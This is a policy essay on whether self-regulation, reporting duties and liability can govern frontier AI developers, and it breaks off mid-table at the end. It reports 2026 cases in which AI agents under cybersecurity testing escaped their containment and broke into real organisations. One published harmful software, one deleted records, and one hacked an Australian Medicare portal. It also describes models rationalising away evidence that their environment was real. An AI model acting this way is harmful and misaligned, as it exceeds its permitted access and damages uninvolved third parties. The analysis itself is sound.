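OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Within a day the company found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests,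 had left a connection open.

One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 strangers' systems, then used information from one of them to get into a security company. The third broke into an unrelated company and stopped once it had identified the target as real.

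Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July and the public three days later. The two it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. The earliest case dated from April, so the victims had gone about three months without knowing they might need to change their passwords.

The first search missed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic found while gathering records for METR and disclosed in September. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It also took back part of its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, because the models had written that they believed the internet was simulated. It now thinks the models explained away strong evidence that the internet was real and pursued the task recklessly.

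Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and some of its riskier training. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the models off the internet by default, to check this before each test, and to tell the model plainly what it may not touch.

These measures took staff time and delayed work, but investors don't seem to have abandoned the company. That autumn, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that the company was preparing what could be the largest share offering ever. The shares might still have fetched more without the incidents.

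### Two readings of the same summer

Defenders of self-regulation can cite much of this record in their favor. Neither company waited for an official to order a search or stop the tests. One company's admission led its rival to check its own work within two days. The rival then published what it found and urged others to check too. Customers and competitors will read such reports, so engineers who set up later tests will have a better idea of what can go wrong. Hayek thought useful practices spread in much this way.

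Anthropic had also begun shifting substantial resources to security before anything became public. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a company-wide effort that started in April, in which about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features.

But the same account supports the less flattering reading, since both companies protected their own property better than other people's. Anthropic's April effort concentrated on model weights, customer data and the company's own computers. Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", which is where its models were reaching strangers. At OpenAI, the alarm that led to the discovery went off when the agents targeted OpenAI itself. American chemical companies similarly cut accidents at their plants but not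 the pollution that drifted away.

The victims had not agreed to take part in an experiment either. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a little harsh, because Anthropic might have reviewed the records later for another reason. But Anthropic began its search only because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI could compare its own investigation with Hugging Face's. If the agents had chosen a victim with weaker security, both companies might have made their discoveries much later.

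Both readings can be right, because they concern different stages. The companies had good reasons to fix a failure that everyone knew about, but weaker reasons to prevent it or to look for failures that would harm only strangers. That favours an enforced rule for containment, although a rule that only required OpenAI to seal its test environment might not have helped, because the company thought it had already done so. A duty to monitor the tests would have been more likely to help.

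### Which of these harms people can undo

The people who suffered these break-ins could repair some of the damage.

| What the agents affected | What happened in 2026 | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and similar credentials | Hugging Face replaced the ones it knew the agents had taken | Yes, once they know |
| Servers | Hugging Face rebuilt the machines the agents had entered | Yes, with work |
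| A company's records | One of Anthropic's models deleted some | Only with a backup |
| Private data and code | Agents copied some | No, though the owner may lose little |

The first row depends on someone noticing the theft. A stolen password is easy to replace on the day of a break-in, but if nobody replaces it for three months, other intruders may use it to get in. Fast discovery therefore makes harm easier to reverse, which is another reason monitoring matters.

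Luck partly explains why the damage wasn't worse. OpenAI's agents had enough control over some of Hugging Face's systems to change how they ran. The agents were looking for help with a test, but an attacker with the same access could have wiped the servers or demanded a ransom.

### When a test gives the wrong answer

When a capability test makes a harmless model look dangerous, the developer bears nearly all the losses, because it delays a product and loses sales. If the test misses a real danger, the developer releases the model with too few safeguards, and much of the harm falls on the people its users attack. The developer may still want accurate tests, partly because a high score on a difficult task is good advertising. But customers pay for ability, so a company has more to gain from measuring what a model can do than from finding out when it would behave recklessly.

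Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed the recklessness. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It later built one, and the model that had published the harmful software, Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30 per cent, which is a real improvement but still alarming. Anthropic isn't sure how well the exercise predicts behaviour outside a simulation.

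A badly designed test can also cause harm directly. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of the tasks were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent with a solvable task had less reason to look elsewhere.

Outside organizations do much of this work. All four of Anthropic's incidents arose in tests built by the same partner, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. A law that binds only developers could fail to cover such a partner. But private contracts can fill this gap fairly well, because a testing company will accept strict conditions to keep the developer's business.

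How a developer releases a model determines whether it can correct for a wrong test result. If customers use the model through the developer's own computers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it, though it can't undo an attack that has already happened. If the developer has published the weights, it can't add safeguards or withdraw the model.

### Stolen weights

Developers have stronger reasons of their own to take care with the security of model weights than with the other three functions. A rival that stole the weights could sell the same service without paying the enormous cost of training. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models among the things the company most needs to prevent. By August the company had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the systems that hold its weights and set its computing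 clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

A foreign state might use a stolen model to break into another country's banks or power stations rather than to sell anything, and most of the damage would fall on people who had never dealt with the developer. Something similar happened in 2017, when an unknown group published hacking tools taken from America's National Security Agency. After that, nobody could take the tools back. Attackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea built one of them into a program called WannaCry, which locked computers around the world. British hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments for patients who had nothing to do with the agency.

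An example with invented numbers shows why one company's budget won't reflect this harm. Suppose that better security costs $300 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of theft by a state from 10 to 5 per cent. A theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost advantage and cost everyone else $20 billion. The company's expected saving is

5% × $2 billion = $100 million a year,

so it has no financial reason to pay $300 million. The expected saving to everyone else is

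5% × $20 billion = $1 billion a year,

which is more than three times the price. This company needn't be judgment-proof for the problem to arise. It might easily be able to pay $20 billion, but the victims of a secret attack may never learn which model the attackers used, so they would not know whom to sue. The company's own loss also shrinks when it releases a better model, while the stolen one can stay dangerous for longer.

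*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, set out five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them. RAND judged that the highest level wasn't yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. That judgement is more than two years old, so it is more useful as a standard for comparison than as a description of today's defences.

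Developers' own statements suggest a security gap remains. Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025, but the threats it promised to withstand did not include state programmes that specifically target the company. In November 2026 it announced that it would delay training, partly to protect its weights better, which suggests it still wasn't satisfied with its security. The company deserves credit for saying so, but a competitor with lower standards could have gone ahead with training.

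If only a state can provide the highest level of protection, a law requiring companies to reach that level would demand something they can't do alone. A more sensible law could set a lower minimum for every frontier developer and have developers work with government to defend against the most capable spies. Classical liberals should be fairly comfortable with this division, since they already see defence against foreign states as the government's job.

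### Misuse safeguards and weights that anyone can download

When a safeguard against misuse fails, the user's victim is harmed first. The developer may lose customers who don't want to be associated with a crime, but the user who got past the safeguard is unlikely to complain. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can limit further harm by closing the loophole, banning the account and watching for similar requests.

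Safeguards can also be too strict. When Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the July attack, leading commercial models refused to help because the material contained real attack commands. The investigators had to use GLM-5.2 instead, a model with published weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they ran on their own machines. Hugging Face makes its money from hosting such models, so it has an interest in telling this story, but it also said that it wasn't arguing against safeguards. Developers have good commercial reasons to fix this kind of failure, because the people their models wrongly refuse are customers.

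Once a developer publishes a model's weights (an open-weight release), it can no longer see users' requests, force anyone to install a safer version, or switch the model off. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about two weeks somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people who had already downloaded the weights kept their copies. Later that year, in *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues reported removing the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

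This creates a difficulty for anyone who wants the same rule for every developer.

| Possible rule | Developer that runs the model itself | Developer that publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor users and cut off those who misuse the model | Can comply | Can't comply, so the rule amounts to a ban |
| The same, but with an exemption for published weights | Must comply | Escapes the duty by publishing |
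| Before release, show that the model is safe enough without any safeguard that users could remove | Can comply, and may count the safeguards it controls | Can comply if the model is safe enough without them |

The third rule is the most defensible as a general rule. It holds both developers to the same standard, which is harder to meet with published weights because they carry more risk. Hayek wanted the law to treat people alike, which doesn't require it to burden them equally. But a lawmaker should be suspicious if the largest companies, which mostly sell access to models they run on their own computers, ask for a very strict version that would shut out free competing models.

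Even a well-written American law would restrict only the developers the United States can enforce it against, and people around the world could still download foreign weights. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of the models behind the July attack. If it is right, American safeguards against this kind of misuse will mostly give people time to repair their systems. That time could be valuable, but the case for an expensive rule weakens as the gap between the best open and closed models narrows.

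### What evidence would settle the matter

The July incidents show who bore the risk more clearly than who finally paid. To find out who paid, an economist would add up all the losses from an incident and work out what share fell on the developer, through its own repairs and delays or through payments to victims. Self-interest would be a good substitute for law if that share was usually close to 100 per cent, but not if it was closer to 10 per cent.

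Settlements would provide part of the answer. If OpenAI gave Hugging Face enough to cover its clean-up, the company that caused the cost would have borne it without a court ruling. The terms would have to be public for other developers to learn from them and for outsiders to distinguish compensation from an ordinary business deal.

Insurance records could give more evidence of who pays. An insurer that pays a hacked company can often sue whoever caused the loss, so a victim that doesn't want to sue may not need to. If insurers regularly recover their money from developers, liability works better than Delangue's reluctance to sue suggests. Other policyholders pay for the developers' mistakes if insurers instead cover the claims by raising everyone's premiums.

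Security budgets would be useful evidence if companies separated spending on protecting themselves from spending on protecting others. A jump in containment spending after July would suggest that bad publicity prompts companies to spend more on it. Testing this would require figures from well before the incidents, since Anthropic's effort began in April, and from developers with no incidents to report. It would also require accounting for competition for engineers, which can raise a security budget without improving safety.

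None of these figures would fully capture the risk, because they leave out losses that nearly happened. Hugging Face's costs would have been much higher if the agents had deleted its data. After a run of low-cost incidents, developers could therefore appear to be covering the costs they impose, even if they were exposing third parties to a small chance of a much larger loss.

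## Whether outsiders can check what developers report

Customers who want to avoid careless developers have to know which ones are careless. Insurers and judges need similar information, and developers hold most of it. Self-regulation and liability both work better if developers disclose it voluntarily.

Buyers can push companies to disclose safety test results voluntarily by treating silence as bad news, but only if they can check the results and know that each company has some. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 how this works. The company with the safest product publishes its results to stand out. Buyers then assume that every silent company is worse, so the second safest publishes too, and so on down the line. But when an AI developer reports no break-ins, outsiders usually can't tell whether it had none, hid some or never looked.

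### What companies published after two sets of promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on matters such as testing, information sharing and the security of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that 16 signatories had kept them. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for the answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

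The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and non-members 41 per cent. This is weak evidence that industry bodies help, because the members may already have been more careful before joining.

Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights. Some of these scores may be unfairly low, because only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights. Other scores were too generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated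 audio and images because they didn't produce any.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories had not met every part of the promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, later counted 12 published frameworks and six signatories without one. They scored the 12 against 65 criteria, most of them from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

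The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The standard was deliberately ambitious, but a company that copied the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The companies lost many points for vague wording, and most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped with the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42.

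Outsiders could catch some broken promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the document that normally contains them. Anyone could see that the document was missing. A promise to watch agents during internal tests is much harder to check.

### What a safety grade measures

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades developers more broadly. In the December 2025 edition, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI received some of the worst possible grades for managing the most extreme risks (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. That edition ranked Anthropic first and Mistral last (Future of Life Institute, 2026, *AI Safety Index*).

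| Study | What the researchers scored | Companies | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments | 16 | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of the frameworks promised in 2024 | 12 | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | Public evidence and survey answers | 9 | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |

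Developers' rankings depend heavily on what researchers count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made firmer commitments in its framework. AI Lab Watch considered a wider range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

All three studies mainly measure what companies say about themselves. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Anthropic's models had broken into at least two organisations by then, but Anthropic didn't know, so the experts couldn't have discovered the incidents by reading the evidence more carefully.

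The index contains some evidence that legal pressure increases disclosure. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks. The first four had also weakened earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it may have chosen demanding indicators, but anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

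### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case is a good test of voluntary reporting because the victim hadn't noticed the intrusion, so OpenAI could choose when to disclose it. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal held no patient records, but the agent read internal files and created a small test file on the server.

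ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tips from the public |
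| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of it |

OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who made the breach public on 24 September, said OpenAI's chief executive had admitted that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here" (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*).

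On Australian dates, 83 days passed between the break-in and the email. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the incident and at least 29 more to tell the victim. A reporting deadline could shorten only the second delay, and OpenAI would have needed better monitoring to shorten the first. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required the notice by about 15 August, and California's 15-day deadline by 27 August, if either law had covered the incident.

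On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, with six examples that did not include the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware explains that the framework puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track". Some delay in telling the public makes sense, because an announcement could help other attackers before the victim has fixed the flaw. But this doesn't justify delay in telling the victim, who needs to know about the flaw to fix it.

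The Australian side also had weaknesses. OpenAI had sent its warning to an inbox that staff checked once a day and often received hoaxes. One official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Governments can find incidents embarrassing too, so a report to an official may not reach the public.

Other cases make voluntary reporting look better. In July Anthropic notified victims who hadn't noticed anything. Both Anthropic and OpenAI told the European Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. In September OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, though it said the models hadn't compromised any of the sites.

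Developers sometimes report embarrassing incidents that nobody else has noticed. But nobody knows how often they leave such incidents unreported, because the public record contains only incidents that somebody found and disclosed.

### Why it can be costly to report alone

Candour has brought OpenAI political and legal scrutiny. After the company published its account of the Hugging Face break-in, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, called its decision to continue testing "reckless", and complained that it had redacted important details (CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). Australia began to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Some of this scrutiny was deserved, but a company that kept a similar incident secret would have faced none.

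An example with invented figures shows how this affects the decision to report. Suppose two developers have each had an incident. If both report, customers see that both have had incidents, and each company loses $10 million in sales. If only one reports, it loses $50 million because some of its customers move to the rival, which looks safer. A company that hides its incident has a 10 per cent chance of exposure, which would cost it $200 million, so the expected cost of hiding is $20 million.

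| Expected cost to a developer | Its rival reports | Its rival hides |
|---|---|---|
| It reports | $10 million | $50 million |
| It hides | $20 million | $20 million |

Each company is better off doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is reporting or hiding. A legal duty on both can move them from hiding to reporting by changing what each expects of the other. It also makes silence easier to interpret, since a company that says nothing under that duty is claiming that it has nothing to report.

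The fine matters less if developers trust each other to comply. When a developer expects its rival to hide, reporting is worthwhile only if the fine adds $30 million to the expected cost of hiding. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the fine would have to be $300 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation would add only $100,000. The daily fines in the proposed FRONTIER Act could reach $300 million after 300 days.

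A duty to report can discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company that finds none has nothing to report. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI may want its rivals to have to do monitoring that it already does, but the change would still address the longer of the two delays in the Medicare case.

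### The danger of defensive paperwork

Opponents of compulsory reporting argue that the government could receive more reports but learn less from each. An engineer who volunteers an account wants others to understand the failure, but a company that must file one may have its lawyers write it, and they want to satisfy the rule without admitting anything.

Banking gives this argument some support. American banks must report suspicious transactions, and they face penalties if they miss one but usually none if they report a harmless one. They filed about 4.6 million reports in 2023. The economist Előd Takáts has shown in theory that such penalties can lead banks to report so much that investigators can't pick out the cases that matter.

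The volume of reports should be less of a problem with only a handful of frontier developers, but vagueness could be just as bad. A report that an agent "accessed an external resource in an unintended manner" might meet a deadline without helping anyone prevent the next incident.

American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. A frontier AI law could similarly protect a developer's technical analysis of an incident from use in lawsuits. Before that analysis, the law could require a short factual notice within days of the incident, which a victim could use in court. The protection shouldn't cover the underlying facts, or developers could keep evidence out of court by including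 it in the analysis.

### The first year of compulsory reports

California's SB 53 has so far given outsiders little information to judge. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services won't publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Ziosi and her co-authors say in the November report on the law's first year that California still has to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

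The law's definition of a critical safety incident is one obstacle. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. The Medicare break-in probably wasn't any of these, because nobody stole weights or got hurt, and the agent's target was an Australian agency rather than its developer.

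The EU has more visible experience. OpenAI sent the Commission a report that the AI Act may not have required, according to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. On 29 August the Commission used its new powers to send unnamed developers binding questions about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). It can fine them for misleading answers. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

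The doubt about whether OpenAI owed a report comes from the Act's definition of a serious incident. An AI system has to malfunction or be involved in an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

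Near misses can therefore fall outside the definition. If an agent entered a power company's network and left without changing anything, its developer could argue that none of these results had followed. The definition also refers to an AI system, while the reporting duty falls on developers of models. A model can misbehave in an internal test before anyone has built a product with it, and lawyers could dispute whether the definition covers that.

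Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act's code of practice helps somewhat by setting a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it doesn't bind developers that haven't signed it.

It may also be unclear who should report an incident that involves many agents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised draft guidelines for a related duty, which covers high-risk uses of AI, because they assumed that one system causes each incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to one developer, so it was clear who should report the attack. If agents from several companies had caused the damage, each company might have left the report to the others.

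### When a broken promise is deception

The Cato Institute relies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and its power over deceptive statements to give the White House Accord some legal force. The same power covers any safety promise a developer publishes. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

The FTC built much of its control over online privacy this way. In 1998 GeoCities, a website host, settled charges that it had misled members about how it used their personal information. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over its privacy claims, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A company's first case often ends in such an order, and large fines come only if the company breaks it. This approach suits Hayek's view that the law should prevent fraud, since officials don't have to decide how private a website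 or how safe an AI model should be.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry covers possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC hadn't said whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly asking for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Investigators could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what happened.

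Deception law protects customers better than third parties. A bank that bought a model because of a false safety claim has a clear complaint, but Services Australia didn't buy the model or rely on any claim about it. The FTC's power over unfair practices might fit better because it covers serious injuries that consumers can't reasonably avoid. The agency would still have to show that a hacked bystander counts as an injured consumer.

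The drawback, as with the Accord, is that companies have a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability. They also report that xAI removed specific capability thresholds from the final version of its draft framework. xAI may not have done this out of fear of lawsuits, but removing the thresholds made the framework harder to violate.

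SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines if they lie about whether they follow it. Developers still choose the framework's wording, unless a law sets minimum contents, as the FRONTIER Act would.

### What an auditor needs to see, and who pays

An auditor can check things that a company shouldn't publish, such as how it guards its weights. The evidence the auditor needs depends on the claim being checked.

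| Claim to check | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The model can't help with a dangerous task | The model without its safeguards, with enough time and computing power to test it properly |
| Agents stayed inside their test environments | Complete records of the runs, and freedom to choose which to search |
| Staff followed the safety plan | Internal documents and private interviews |
| The company fixed earlier faults | A return visit |

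It matters that outside reviewers can choose which records they see, because a company can't hand over evidence of an incident it hasn't found. Anthropic's January break-in, which surfaced while the company was gathering records for METR, is one of the best arguments for outside review. It suggests that a request for records can be useful even before the reviewers have read them.

Companies have begun to promise embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a developer for long periods and could follow a model through training. If staff dismissed an alert, as happened at OpenAI in June, these evaluators might notice at the time rather than read about it afterwards. METR's reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest developers have come to this, but those reviews depend on an invitation and give METR no right to stay. Evaluators can do more if the company can't remove them for asking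 unwelcome questions and if they can publish their conclusions without its approval, though it could still have a say over trade secrets.

When a company chooses and pays its own examiner, the result may not be trustworthy, as the credit-rating agencies showed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) suggests a remedy, based on a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

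Frontier developers could pay into a similar fund, which would assign auditors and have a second team repeat some of their work. Pollution is easier to measure than a model's tendency to break into a government website, so two honest teams might disagree. The second team could still check whether the first had searched the records it claimed to. The White House Accord has no such fund and leaves each company to hire its own auditor.

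## Whether competition defeats voluntary pauses

A developer can keep selling its models while it improves its security, but pausing training gives its rivals time to pull ahead. Pausing may therefore be the safety function where a careful company loses most to a careless one. Game theorists have mostly been pessimistic about restraint in such races, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026.

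### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works properly equals the team's safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

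Two numbers, µ and e, describe the race. If µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The number e measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, so at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, and then it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at

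s = µ/(en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The table gives some cases, including two in which the teams know more.

| Teams | µ | e | Whose capability each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Nobody's | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Nobody's | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Nobody's | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Nobody's | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Its own | 33% |
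| 2 | 2 | 1 | Everyone's | 42% |

The race becomes more dangerous with more teams and safer when teams care less about losing. Surprisingly, knowledge adds to the danger in the last two rows. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is, so it takes few precautions if a rival is close behind.

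This result complicates the case for more disclosure by developers, but it concerns capabilities, while most reporting duties concern incidents and safeguards. The teams also choose their safety level only once, so they can't use what they learn to respond to a rival that cheats.

### When a rule helps the racers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when regulating a race would improve on what the racers do by themselves. In their game, a team that skips precautions works s times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. (Here s is speed, not safety.)

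When a large prize is close, speed decides who gets it. If every team is careless, the race ends s times sooner, but each team keeps its winnings with a probability of only 1 − p. The teams as a group therefore do better if they are all careful when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

It takes a higher risk to persuade each team separately. A careless team takes the whole prize from a careful rival and half of it from a careless one. A careful team gets half against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind, carelessness wins it three times as much of the prize on average. Teams therefore tend towards care without a rule only if

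p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If careless teams work one and a half times as fast, the game has three zones.

| Risk of disaster | Best for the teams as a group | What teams tend to do | Effect of a rule requiring care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Care | Care | None |

This supports the classical liberal suspicion that regulating a race can do harm. But Han and colleagues count only the effects on the racers. At a 25 per cent risk of disaster, the teams gain 12.5 per cent on average if they are all careless (1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125), so a rule counts as harmful in this game. People outside the race who might be hurt would probably disagree that the rule is harmful.

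### Whether rivals could slow down by themselves

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about restraint without government. They model two profit-seeking companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances steadily. A disaster becomes possible only once one company's capability gets ahead of safety, and it could end both companies' profits for good. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer in their interest, and they can sustain a safe pace without a law. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible.

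Two competing companies may not slow down until the risk is uncomfortably high. Suppose that their profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race, and by 5 per cent if both keep pace with safety. They then do better by keeping pace only if the risk of losing everything by racing exceeds 5 per cent a year, because the extra growth outweighs any smaller risk. At 3 per cent a year they would do better by racing, although the chance of disaster within ten years would be about 26 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the companies also cared about losses to society.

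They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. So although information made the one-off race more dangerous, it helps companies that can watch and respond to each other. The frontier industry is closer to this second situation, since companies release several models a year.

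*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the prospect of coming second destroys the value of waiting. The disagreement depends largely on what the leader wins. A company that can catch up later loses only some income by pausing, but it could lose everything if the first company to build a very powerful AI would dominate the market permanently.

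*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people in a laboratory game behaved much as these models would suggest. Participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A developer that pauses alone may therefore be more tempted to develop unsafely later, when it is trying to catch up.

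*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what one company's restraint would achieve. In its model, three developers divide their computing power between research that makes AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. In the main example, each developer uses half of its computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

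| Who slows down | What the others do | Chance of catastrophe |
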